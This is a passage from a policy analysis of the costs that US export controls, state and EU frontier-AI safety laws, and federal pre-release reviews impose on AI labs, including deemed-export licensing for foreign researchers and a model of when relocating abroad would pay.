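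The lab then applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for her alone, because BIS returns any application that lists more than one foreign person. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) call for her passport, visa and work authorisation, a letter describing her duties and the technology, the lab's control plan, and a résumé covering her education, jobs, research and any military service. The lab must explain any gaps in the résumé and give a dollar value for the export, which can be a nominal $1.

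While BIS and other agencies review the application, Chen can work for the lab but can't access the controlled material. Licence exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but according to Just Security, no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. BIS's policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts the conditions.

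Under the standard conditions, Chen certifies in writing that she understands the licence and won't pass the technology on without first getting any authorisation the EAR require. The lab reports to BIS every year on her job and immigration status. The licence lapses if she loses her visa or work permit, and she no longer needs it once she gets a green card.

The Bureau of Industry and Security can also restrict what foreign employees work on. An older version of its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Nationals* limited them to the minimum technology their jobs required, for two years at a time. Its conditions for some chip engineers ruled out several lithography methods and "neutral network technology", presumably a misprint for neural networks.

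If the lab moved Chen to testing whether models can help design weapons, the ITAR could apply, and the lab would probably have to keep her off that project. She could still do most other research there.

### How long licences take and how often BIS refuses them

BIS's figures combine deemed exports with every other kind of licence. In fiscal 2023 it processed 37,943 applications in an average of 38 days, approving 85 per cent, returning 13 per cent without a decision and denying 2 per cent. In calendar 2025 it processed about 30,500 in an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The agency notes that this average is within the 90-day statutory benchmark and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth* reports another likely cause, the loss of licensing staff. But the average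 was already 60 days in 2024, so most of the increase since 2023 came before both the shutdown and the second Trump administration.

Exporters describe much longer waits. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), 56 per cent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days. Only 31 firms gave substantive answers, CSIS could not verify them, and firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. But BIS's average covers only processed applications, so one that has been pending for a year doesn't raise the average until BIS acts on it.

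Chen's application would probably be harder than average. BIS denied or returned about 26 per cent of the 5,064 China applications it reviewed in 2022, according to testimony reported by David Shepardson of Reuters. UrduPoint's *US Reviewed 5,064 Export, Reexport License Applications On China In 2022* reports from the same testimony that these applications took about 90 days on average, compared with 43 days overall. These figures don't show whether applications for employees fared differently from those for shipments of goods.

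Deemed exports made up 40 per cent, or about 310, of the 777 licences that the Bureau of Industry and Security approved for China in fiscal 2002. The bureau compiles separate statistics on deemed-export licences, but the latest edition on its list of licensing analyses ends in 2022, before the recent slowdown.

Even a precise refusal rate would understate the effect on hiring. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* notes that firms rarely spend time and money on an application they expect to lose. A lab that doubts it can get a licence for Chen may hire someone else without applying, and the refusal rate would not include that decision.

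### Exempting employees, or locking them out

In October 2022, the US government restricted China's access to advanced chips and chip-making technology, but BIS and other agencies excluded deemed exports from the new licence requirements. A US company could therefore share the newly controlled technology with a Chinese engineer in California without a licence under those rules. According to the inspector general, officials judged that the security benefits of foreign talent outweighed the risk that Chinese employees would unlawfully pass technology to China. BIS later asked for public comments, and most supported the exclusion. Respondents warned that licensing would hinder recruitment and force companies to remove experienced staff from their work.

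The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was similarly lenient. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule's control on model weights required no deemed-export licence for "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or the favoured allied countries. The exemption depended on the employer's home country, so it would have covered a Chinese citizen with a permanent job at Anthropic. As written, it would not have covered a temporary contractor.

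The June 2026 directive had no such exemption when it took effect, so it shut out even Anthropic's employees from allied countries.

The scope of a rule matters far more to a lab than the paperwork for each licence. Suppose a lab has 2,000 technical staff, including 600 foreign persons, 150 of whom are Chinese citizens. If only the Chinese citizens need licences, and one in twenty of them works with controlled technology, the lab files seven or eight applications. Under the 2025 exemption, permanent staff would have needed no licences to use the weights. An order like the one in June would bar all 600 foreign persons from using the model from the first day.

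Just Security, citing The Information, reports that administration officials raised the idea of barring foreign employees at US labs from accessing frontier models, but industry opposition kept it out of the June 2026 executive order on AI. Such a ban would prevent a lab from using much of its research staff on its most important work, however much it spent on compliance.

The government has also endorsed a milder approach. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued a week before the letter to Anthropic, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but the memorandum doesn't require labs to vet anyone. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive intelligence to itself and send the lab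 only a recommendation about access, which would ease the conflict with Californian law. The lab and the employee would then both depend on a judgment whose reasons they couldn't see.

### Whether researchers leave because of the rules

Just Security warns that policies which make labs unwilling to hire foreigners will "push talent abroad", with China the main alternative. This is plausible, but the article doesn't measure it. Its figures show how much US AI depends on foreign researchers, which is a reason to worry about losing them but not evidence that they are leaving.

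The evidence from employers is mostly about hiring. According to Lin's *US chipmakers lament slowing license approvals process for hiring Chinese nationals*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report from around 2019, approvals that had usually taken a few weeks were taking six to eight months. The delays affected hundreds of jobs at companies including Intel and Qualcomm, and some companies lost candidates they considered critical. But those candidates may still have taken jobs in the US, for example at software companies that needed no licence to hire them.

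A more recent survey has the same gap. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports that 35 per cent of companies complained of delays in deemed-export licences, and that some had trouble recruiting foreigners and staffing research projects. The US-China Business Council, which ran the survey, represents companies that want easier licensing. Only about 20 firms appear to have answered this question, so 35 per cent is roughly seven companies, from industries that include manufacturing, energy and healthcare.

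The timing also makes export rules a less likely cause of any departures from frontier labs before June 2026. Until then, BIS had never enforced a licence requirement on access to a frontier model. The 2022 chip controls exempted employees, and so did most of the 2025 rule on weights. Older controls on chips or encryption may have affected some jobs, and researchers may have feared stricter rules, but the direct burden on most AI researchers was probably small.

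Visa policy and pay could easily have larger effects than export rules, and the effects of visas and export rules are hard to separate because both apply to the same people. Chen needs a licence only until she gets a green card, so if she has to wait years for one, she also needs the licence for longer. If she then leaves, either policy could be the cause. She might also leave for a better offer. Just Security notes that Beijing recruits researchers through programmes such as Qiming, and has approached leading scientists with no ties to China.

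A fairer test would compare Chinese researchers whose jobs need a licence with those whose jobs don't, among people with the same kind of visa, at the same company and on similar pay. If the first group left the country more often, export rules would be a likely cause. BIS already gathers part of the data, because when a licensed employee leaves, the employer must report the reason, if it knows, and whether the person is going abroad. Counting those reports would still miss everyone who never got a licence or never applied for the job.

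Moving the researcher to a foreign office doesn't necessarily remove the need for a licence. The EAR also cover deemed re-exports, in which someone abroad releases controlled US technology to a national of a third country. If the lab sent Chen to London, showing her the same design data could still count as an export to China, which would require a licence unless one of the exclusions for staff abroad applied.

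## What safety laws and pre-release reviews require, and estimates of their cost

A lab that releases a frontier model has to follow state safety laws and may face a federal review, even if it has no foreign staff or customers. Labs that sell in Europe have duties there too.

### The state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold the Diffusion Rule used. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

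These companies must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Each company sets its own standard, because the law doesn't prescribe a test or a score at which a model must be held back. The state can penalise a company for breaking its standard or misleading the public about it. This makes the law fairly cheap to obey, but also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise as little as possible.

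A developer releasing a new frontier model must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played in them. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report a serious safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

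New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has much the same structure. A developer that changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. The main differences are that developers must report incidents within 72 hours and that the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after the first violation.

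Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its penalties match New York's, but it is the only one of the three laws to require a yearly independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The audits start in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must show the auditor whatever the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of documents it published in redacted form. The auditor then reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework requirements.

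A representative of TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, the Daily Herald reported. The objection has some force, because auditors of catastrophic-risk controls lack the settled rules that financial auditors rely on and have little to go on except the lab's own framework. Legislators responded by clarifying who could act as an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect trade secrets. They also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. The amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, among others.

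### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act covers more models than the state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it has no revenue threshold. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would pass 10^25 operations in under 12 days.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, although some open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement. If a model poses systemic risk, the provider must also notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft.

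These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet them. A signatory writes a safety and security framework and, before releasing each model, sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. In many cases it must also bring in outside evaluators. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

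| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the full duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500m | Frontier developers with revenue above $500m | Frontier developers with revenue above $500m | Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations |
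| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ far more than the duties. For a lab with annual turnover of $30 billion, a penalty of 3 per cent of turnover would be $900 million, while New York's maximum for a repeat violation would be about an hour's revenue.

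### How far one framework can serve several laws

State laws on frontier AI safety are similar enough that "patchwork" does not describe them well, although companies often complain of one and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the RAISE Act harmonises directly with California's law, and Illinois borrowed many of its core duties from both. DLA Piper (2026) calls the three laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audits.

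A lab can therefore reuse most of its paperwork. In Illinois, it doesn't need a separate transparency report if the information is already in a longer document such as a system card, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. System cards are the technical reports that frontier labs already publish with their models. The lab could base its European framework on the same risk assessments, though the Code requires more detail, much of which goes to the regulator rather than the public.

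Estimating the cost of each law separately and adding the results counts shared work more than once. As a hypothetical example, if a framework and its supporting tests take 5,000 hours, and adapting them to each law takes another 500, complying with four laws would take 7,000 hours. Adding four separate estimates would give 22,000.

Incident reporting is harder to combine. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the lab would probably have to tell the EU's AI Office within five days under the Code. It might not have to report to the states, because their definitions of a critical incident generally cover a theft of weights only if it caused harm. If the thieves then used the model in an attack that injured people, the lab would have three days to report in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California. The simplest policy is to follow the shortest deadline everywhere, but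 someone still has to decide within hours which legal definitions an event meets.

The overlap may grow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring labs to implement and publish safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that would require this. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, closely resembles the three state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

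### Federal review before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce restricted Anthropic's models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Because the threshold is classified, a lab has to ask whether its model is covered.

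The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating lab can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that a leaked earlier draft allowed 90 days. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the practical delay can be longer than 30 days because public release typically follows the partner stage.

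The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that companies taking part in pre-release reviews may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and adversarial testing. It adds that storing sensitive details about many models together on government systems could attract attackers.

The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but didn't publish it. Most of what is publicly known comes from people briefed at a White House meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the lab must limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies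 to submit models as close to their final form as possible. A lab that follows this advice can't overlap much of the review with training.

The framework exempts open models and does not restrict them after release. So a lab that publishes its weights avoids the federal review, and usually the export rules too. This is the clearest case so far of a US rule that favours a less controlled form of development. The effect on a company like OpenAI is probably weak, because it would lose far more by giving away its best model than by waiting a month. Developers who already planned to publish their weights gain the most, though SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk duties still apply to open-weight models.

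### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a version of this review before the framework existed. It had shown GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month and was planning a broad launch when two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

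On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, each approved by the government. It had expected to stagger the launch but not to need approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI argued in its announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them. It released the model broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

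Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke more warmly of the process after it ended, calling it "very productive" in an interview quoted in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). He had good reason to be polite, since OpenAI would go through it again with another model within months.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now sets the standards a model must meet, decides who gets it early and decides when the public can have it. In his view, the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The June directive against Anthropic matters to his argument because every other lab saw what could happen to a company that declined a request.

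People with very different politics agree with him. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, predicted when the order came out that it would turn into involuntary preapproval. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he cites the withdrawal of Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

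A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't provide approvals for private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews' repost of the CNBC story. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.6. The executive order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

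That disclaimer means only that one section of the order does not authorise a licensing requirement. It does not limit the export powers that Commerce used ten days later. The administration is right that the order created no licence, but a lab still has reason to fear refusing a review, as critics argue. Nobody outside government knows whether a lab could refuse the review and launch anyway without consequences, and no lab is publicly known to have tried this with a covered model.

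The system may lack the features of an ordinary licensing system, which has published criteria, a deadline for decisions and some way to appeal. In October 2026, Conner was still asking in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped labs from sharing models with foreign governments. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework document. The lack of information is a more immediate problem for smaller developers. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they know too little about.

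### The outside auditors

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In early December they agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised that by 31 December it would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

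The companies therefore have to hire auditors a year before Illinois requires any audit. One firm might be able to do both jobs, which would make the Illinois law cheaper to comply with when it takes effect. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges carry no penalty. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding.

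### What the published cost estimates measure

The best-known US estimate comes from a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in September 2024 but that never took effect. It would have required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, or owning very large computing clusters, to report every quarter on their training plans, their security for model weights and the results of their safety tests. The proposal was based on a Biden executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

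The bureau estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year in total and expected no more than 15 companies to report. Split among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's full-time work. At an assumed $200 an hour, it would cost each company about $67,000. Industry called the estimate too low, and it may well have been. Such estimates cover the time needed to gather and submit information but not the tests themselves, and they tend to omit the meetings in which lawyers, engineers and executives argue over what to disclose. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, each company would need fewer than two full-time employees, at a cost of around $670,000 a year.

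People arguing about the cost of AI regulation often cite two European figures, 17 per cent and €400,000. Both date from 2021, and neither describes a frontier model.

The 17 per cent comes from a study for the European Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and two consultancies. Their reference case was an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. For each requirement in the planned law, they listed the tasks it would create, estimated how long each would take and priced the time. The total was €29,277, or 17 per cent of the development cost. More than €18,000 of that was for making the system robust and accurate and arranging human oversight.

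Benjamin Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) estimates that compliance could cost a business with a turnover of €10 million up to €400,000, and cut its profit by 40 per cent, if it deploys one high-risk system. Mueller wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally critical of the law. Most of the €400,000 is for a quality management system, the set of procedures by which a company checks its own work. The CEPS study had estimated that this would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. The upper setup figure and one year's maintenance add up to roughly €400,000.

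CEPS researchers objected that people were misusing their 17 per cent figure, which was a maximum for a company that did not already meet any of the requirements. Many firms already test their products and keep records, and companies in regulated industries often have a quality management system before they start working with AI. The costs also applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15 per cent of all AI systems, so applying 17 per cent to all European spending on AI greatly exaggerated the burden.

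The high-risk category covers uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added later. Applying the percentage to frontier labs also misreads the method, because the CEPS team estimated the cost of the hours of work and divided it by the price of a small system. For a $1 billion training run, 17 per cent would be $170 million, but nothing in the study suggests that documentation costs rise in proportion to computing costs. The €400,000 figure is more useful for a start-up that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model.

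### Automating the work

These estimates all assume that people do the compliance work. Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI systems will increasingly do it instead. A model could draft a transparency report from test records, compare a revised framework with four statutes, or search logs for events that might count as reportable incidents. Frontier labs are unusually well placed to benefit because they have the best models and pay only the cost of running them.

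The saving depends on how much of the work AI can do. If AI handled 80 per cent of the 333 hours in the bureau's estimate, and checking its output took a tenth as long as doing the work by hand, about 93 hours would remain. AI couldn't do 67 of those hours of work, so making it faster or cheaper would save little more.

O'Keefe and Frazier base a policy proposal on this. A legislature worried about regulating too early could pass a law that takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. This would especially help small companies, which have fewer people to spare for paperwork. But it would be hard to decide when AI had reached that point. Companies would have a reason to insist that their tools weren't ready, and a regulator would need to test the tools to check.

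Some compliance duties are hard to automate because of their purpose. Illinois requires the auditor to be independent of the lab, which limits how much of the audit the lab's own model can do. If a model drafts its own risk assessment, the executive who signs it should want someone else to check it. A lab that finishes its documents in an afternoon may still wait 30 days for the government to finish its review. How long officials take depends partly on their staff and tools. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, has an operating budget of $15 million, according to Axios. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to carry out its duties under the president's AI plan.

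## What the costs add up to for a large lab and a small one

The rules impose four kinds of cost on a lab: paperwork, specialist staff, safeguards and security, and delay. These costs differ enormously in size, and a lab would incur some of them even without the rules.

### What a lab would pay without a law

A lab would pay for much of its safeguards and security anyway. It has a commercial reason to guard its weights, and a bank will want to see test results before building a model into its software. The bank's insurer may ask for the same records. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that labs already assess risks when they plan a large training run, so sharing that assessment with a government would add little.

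However, commercial interest leads a lab to protect its weights according to what it would lose itself, while a government also cares about what thieves could do to everyone else. Belfield cites a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. In September 2024 no company had reached the third, at which it could probably stop a criminal gang or a disloyal employee. If a law required protection against a hostile intelligence service, much of the extra spending would be a real cost of regulation.

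Anthropic's policy has similar limits. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will adopt other measures to slow frontier development only if the whole industry does.

Export lawyers and nationality checks are almost entirely a product of the law, because customers have no use for them.

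Labs sometimes delay or restrict models by choice, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. But a lab can end a voluntary delay as soon as a rival launches something better, which it can't do with a government review.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Those figures imply costs of about $21 billion for the quarter. By the end of September, OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion.

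In the same quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Its revenue isn't fully comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives a more recent figure of about $81 billion in annualized revenue, which Anthropic calculated from 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions.

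*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion for the quarter, which is about $2,200 a second.

### Paperwork

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its abandoned reporting rule would have taken each company 333 hours a year. At $150 an hour, that costs about $50,000, which Anthropic spends in 23 seconds. The rate is lower than the $200 assumed earlier, but close to the $148 an hour that *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) gives for outside cybersecurity consultants.

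The highest estimate Rinehart found came from Peko Wan, who runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. Wan put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours for the first year, and their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140. None of this is good evidence about a frontier lab, but the conclusion hardly depends on which figure is right, because Anthropic spends Wan's upper figure in about six minutes.

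### A month's delay

The loss from a delay is roughly R × s × d ÷ 365, where R is the lab's yearly revenue, s is the share of revenue it loses while it waits, and d is the number of days it waits. Suppose a lab earning $50 billion a year loses 10 per cent of its revenue for 30 days. It loses about $411 million, more than 8,000 times the $50,000 for paperwork. The delay still costs about 500 times as much as Wan's upper figure for paperwork.

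The weakest input is s, the share of revenue lost during the delay. A lab whose new model is under review still sells its older ones, so it loses only the extra spending the new model would have brought in and the revenue from customers who go to a rival. The loss is $82 million if s is 2 per cent and $1.2 billion if it is 30 per cent. Customers who leave may stay away. Losing 1 per cent of revenue permanently would cost this lab $500 million a year, more than the original delay.

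A lab that serves fewer customers needs less computing, so it loses less profit than revenue. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026) estimated the company's gross margin at about 44 per cent. At that margin, the $411 million in lost sales would mean about $181 million in lost profit. But according to EconoTimes, some of Anthropic's computing contracts require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use, so the loss depends on whether it can use the idle chips for other work, such as training.

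These sums are more than paperwork would cost, but they are not large relative to Anthropic's business. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. In the third quarter the company also recorded $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations.

The June withdrawal is the closest thing to a real test. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* said that Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion. The company took in $11.6 billion, even though its two newest models were off the market for the last 18 days of the quarter. The withdrawal may still have cost it a lot, because the models had been on sale for only three days and the forecast may have included little revenue from them.

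Anthropic's growth then slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to stronger competition from OpenAI, users' dislike of several Claude models and problems with Fable's data-retention terms, and mentions claims of a seasonal dip. Some customers may also have left because of the withdrawal, but the published totals can't separate that effect from the others.

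Part of the cost fell on other companies. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

A withdrawal can also make it harder to raise money, though Anthropic still listed in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, had lowered the chance that Anthropic would price its shares before 21 May 2027 from about 88 per cent before the order to 78 per cent after it. It reasoned that Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice, and that regulators would examine this disclosure closely. The prospectus did warn that government actions could cause revenue losses and disruption,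 as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports.

### Amodei's 60 to 90 day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei outlined a law that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Under the same assumptions, this wait would cost a lab earning $50 billion a year between $822 million and $1.23 billion. At Anthropic's annual rate of $81 billion, the cost would be $1.3 billion to $2 billion.

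This probably overstates the cost, because Amodei's wait applies to the lab's own research. If the lab could sell the new model in the meantime, it would lose little until the next model arrived late.

That model would also be less than 90 days late, because researchers could keep working with the older one. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, researchers using the old one for 90 days do what would have taken 60 days with the new one. The wait sets them back by 30 days, and the loss is again $411 million. The more the new model speeds up research, the closer the setback comes to the full 90 days.

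The cost also depends on who else has to wait. If the law covers every US lab, customers gain nothing by switching between them, so s should fall, though rivals abroad could still gain. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that competitors in less regulated regions could grow faster if Western countries tighten their rules.

### When moving would pay

Comparing C with M, as at the start, is too simple for a lab deciding whether to relocate. Compliance costs recur every year, while most of the cost of moving comes once. Moving also leaves some of the rules in place. A better condition is:

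e × C − L > r × M

C is now the yearly cost that the lab pays only because of regulation, and e is the share of C that it escapes by moving. L is what the lab loses each year by being somewhere with fewer chips, researchers or customers. M is the one-off cost of the move, and r is the yearly cost of capital, the return that investors could have earned on the same money elsewhere.

Suppose e is 0.4, L is $2 billion, M is $20 billion and r is 10 per cent. The money spent on moving then costs $2 billion a year, and adding L brings the total to $4 billion. Moving saves the lab money only if the 40 per cent of C that it escapes is more than this, so C must exceed $10 billion a year.

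An illustrative bill for a lab earning $50 billion a year includes $1 million for paperwork, $50 million for a hundred specialists, $500 million for security beyond what the lab would choose, and $822 million for two 30-day waits. These costs total about $1.4 billion and would have to be about seven times as high before moving saved money. Longer waits alone couldn't close the gap, because losing 10 per cent of revenue for the whole year would cost the lab only $5 billion. A permanent order against serving foreigners might close it if the lab earned a large share of its revenue abroad.

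The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | C must exceed |
|---|---|
| No change | $10bn a year |
| Moving escapes 80% of the cost (e = 0.8) | $5bn |
| Moving escapes 20% of the cost (e = 0.2) | $20bn |
| Yearly losses double (L = $4bn) | $15bn |
| The move costs twice as much (M = $40bn) | $15bn |
| Capital costs twice as much (r = 20%) | $15bn |
| The lab must recover the cost of moving within three years | About $25bn |

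A given percentage change in e affects the threshold more than the same change in any of the other three inputs. Halving e doubles the threshold, while doubling any of the others raises it by half. For many duties, e is also likely to be low, because European rules apply to what is sold in the European market and US export rules apply to the technology wherever it goes.

L and M may be much larger than the example assumes. If moving cost Anthropic a tenth of its $81 billion in annual revenue, L would be $8.1 billion and the threshold about $25 billion. Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and supporting infrastructure. If a tenth of that became a cost of moving, M would be $90 billion and the threshold $27.5 billion. Anthropic might be able to use some of the capacity from abroad, which would lower M.

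The last row of the table matters because US rules in this area have changed so quickly. The condition assumes that the lab saves money indefinitely. If it expects the rule to last three years, it has to recover the whole $20 billion in that time, at a cost of about $8 billion a year. The government abandoned enforcement of the Diffusion Rule within four months and lifted the June order in 18 days. A lab that started building data centres abroad in response to either would still have had to pay for them after the reason for moving had gone.

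### Why fixed costs weigh more on small firms

Paperwork is mostly a fixed cost, because a company needs roughly the same risk framework whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The $50,000 is one-millionth of a $50 billion lab's revenue, but 1 per cent of the revenue of a start-up that earns $5 million. Wan's upper figure would be 16 per cent of the start-up's revenue.

The start-up may also pay more for each hour of compliance work. Rinehart points out that California's official estimates for its new privacy rules assume companies use their own staff, but many small firms have to hire specialists. The state estimated that a risk assessment would take 120 hours at a blended rate of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. At the consultants' rate of $148, the same assessment costs $17,760.

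Delay can be even harder on a small firm. A large lab can sell other models while one is under review, but a start-up with a single new product may have nothing else to sell, so s could be 100 per cent. If the start-up has enough cash for six months, a 30-day wait uses up a sixth of it. By comparison, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026.

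### What the thresholds exempt

The state safety laws exempt most small developers from the full duties through thresholds of 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and $500 million in yearly revenue.

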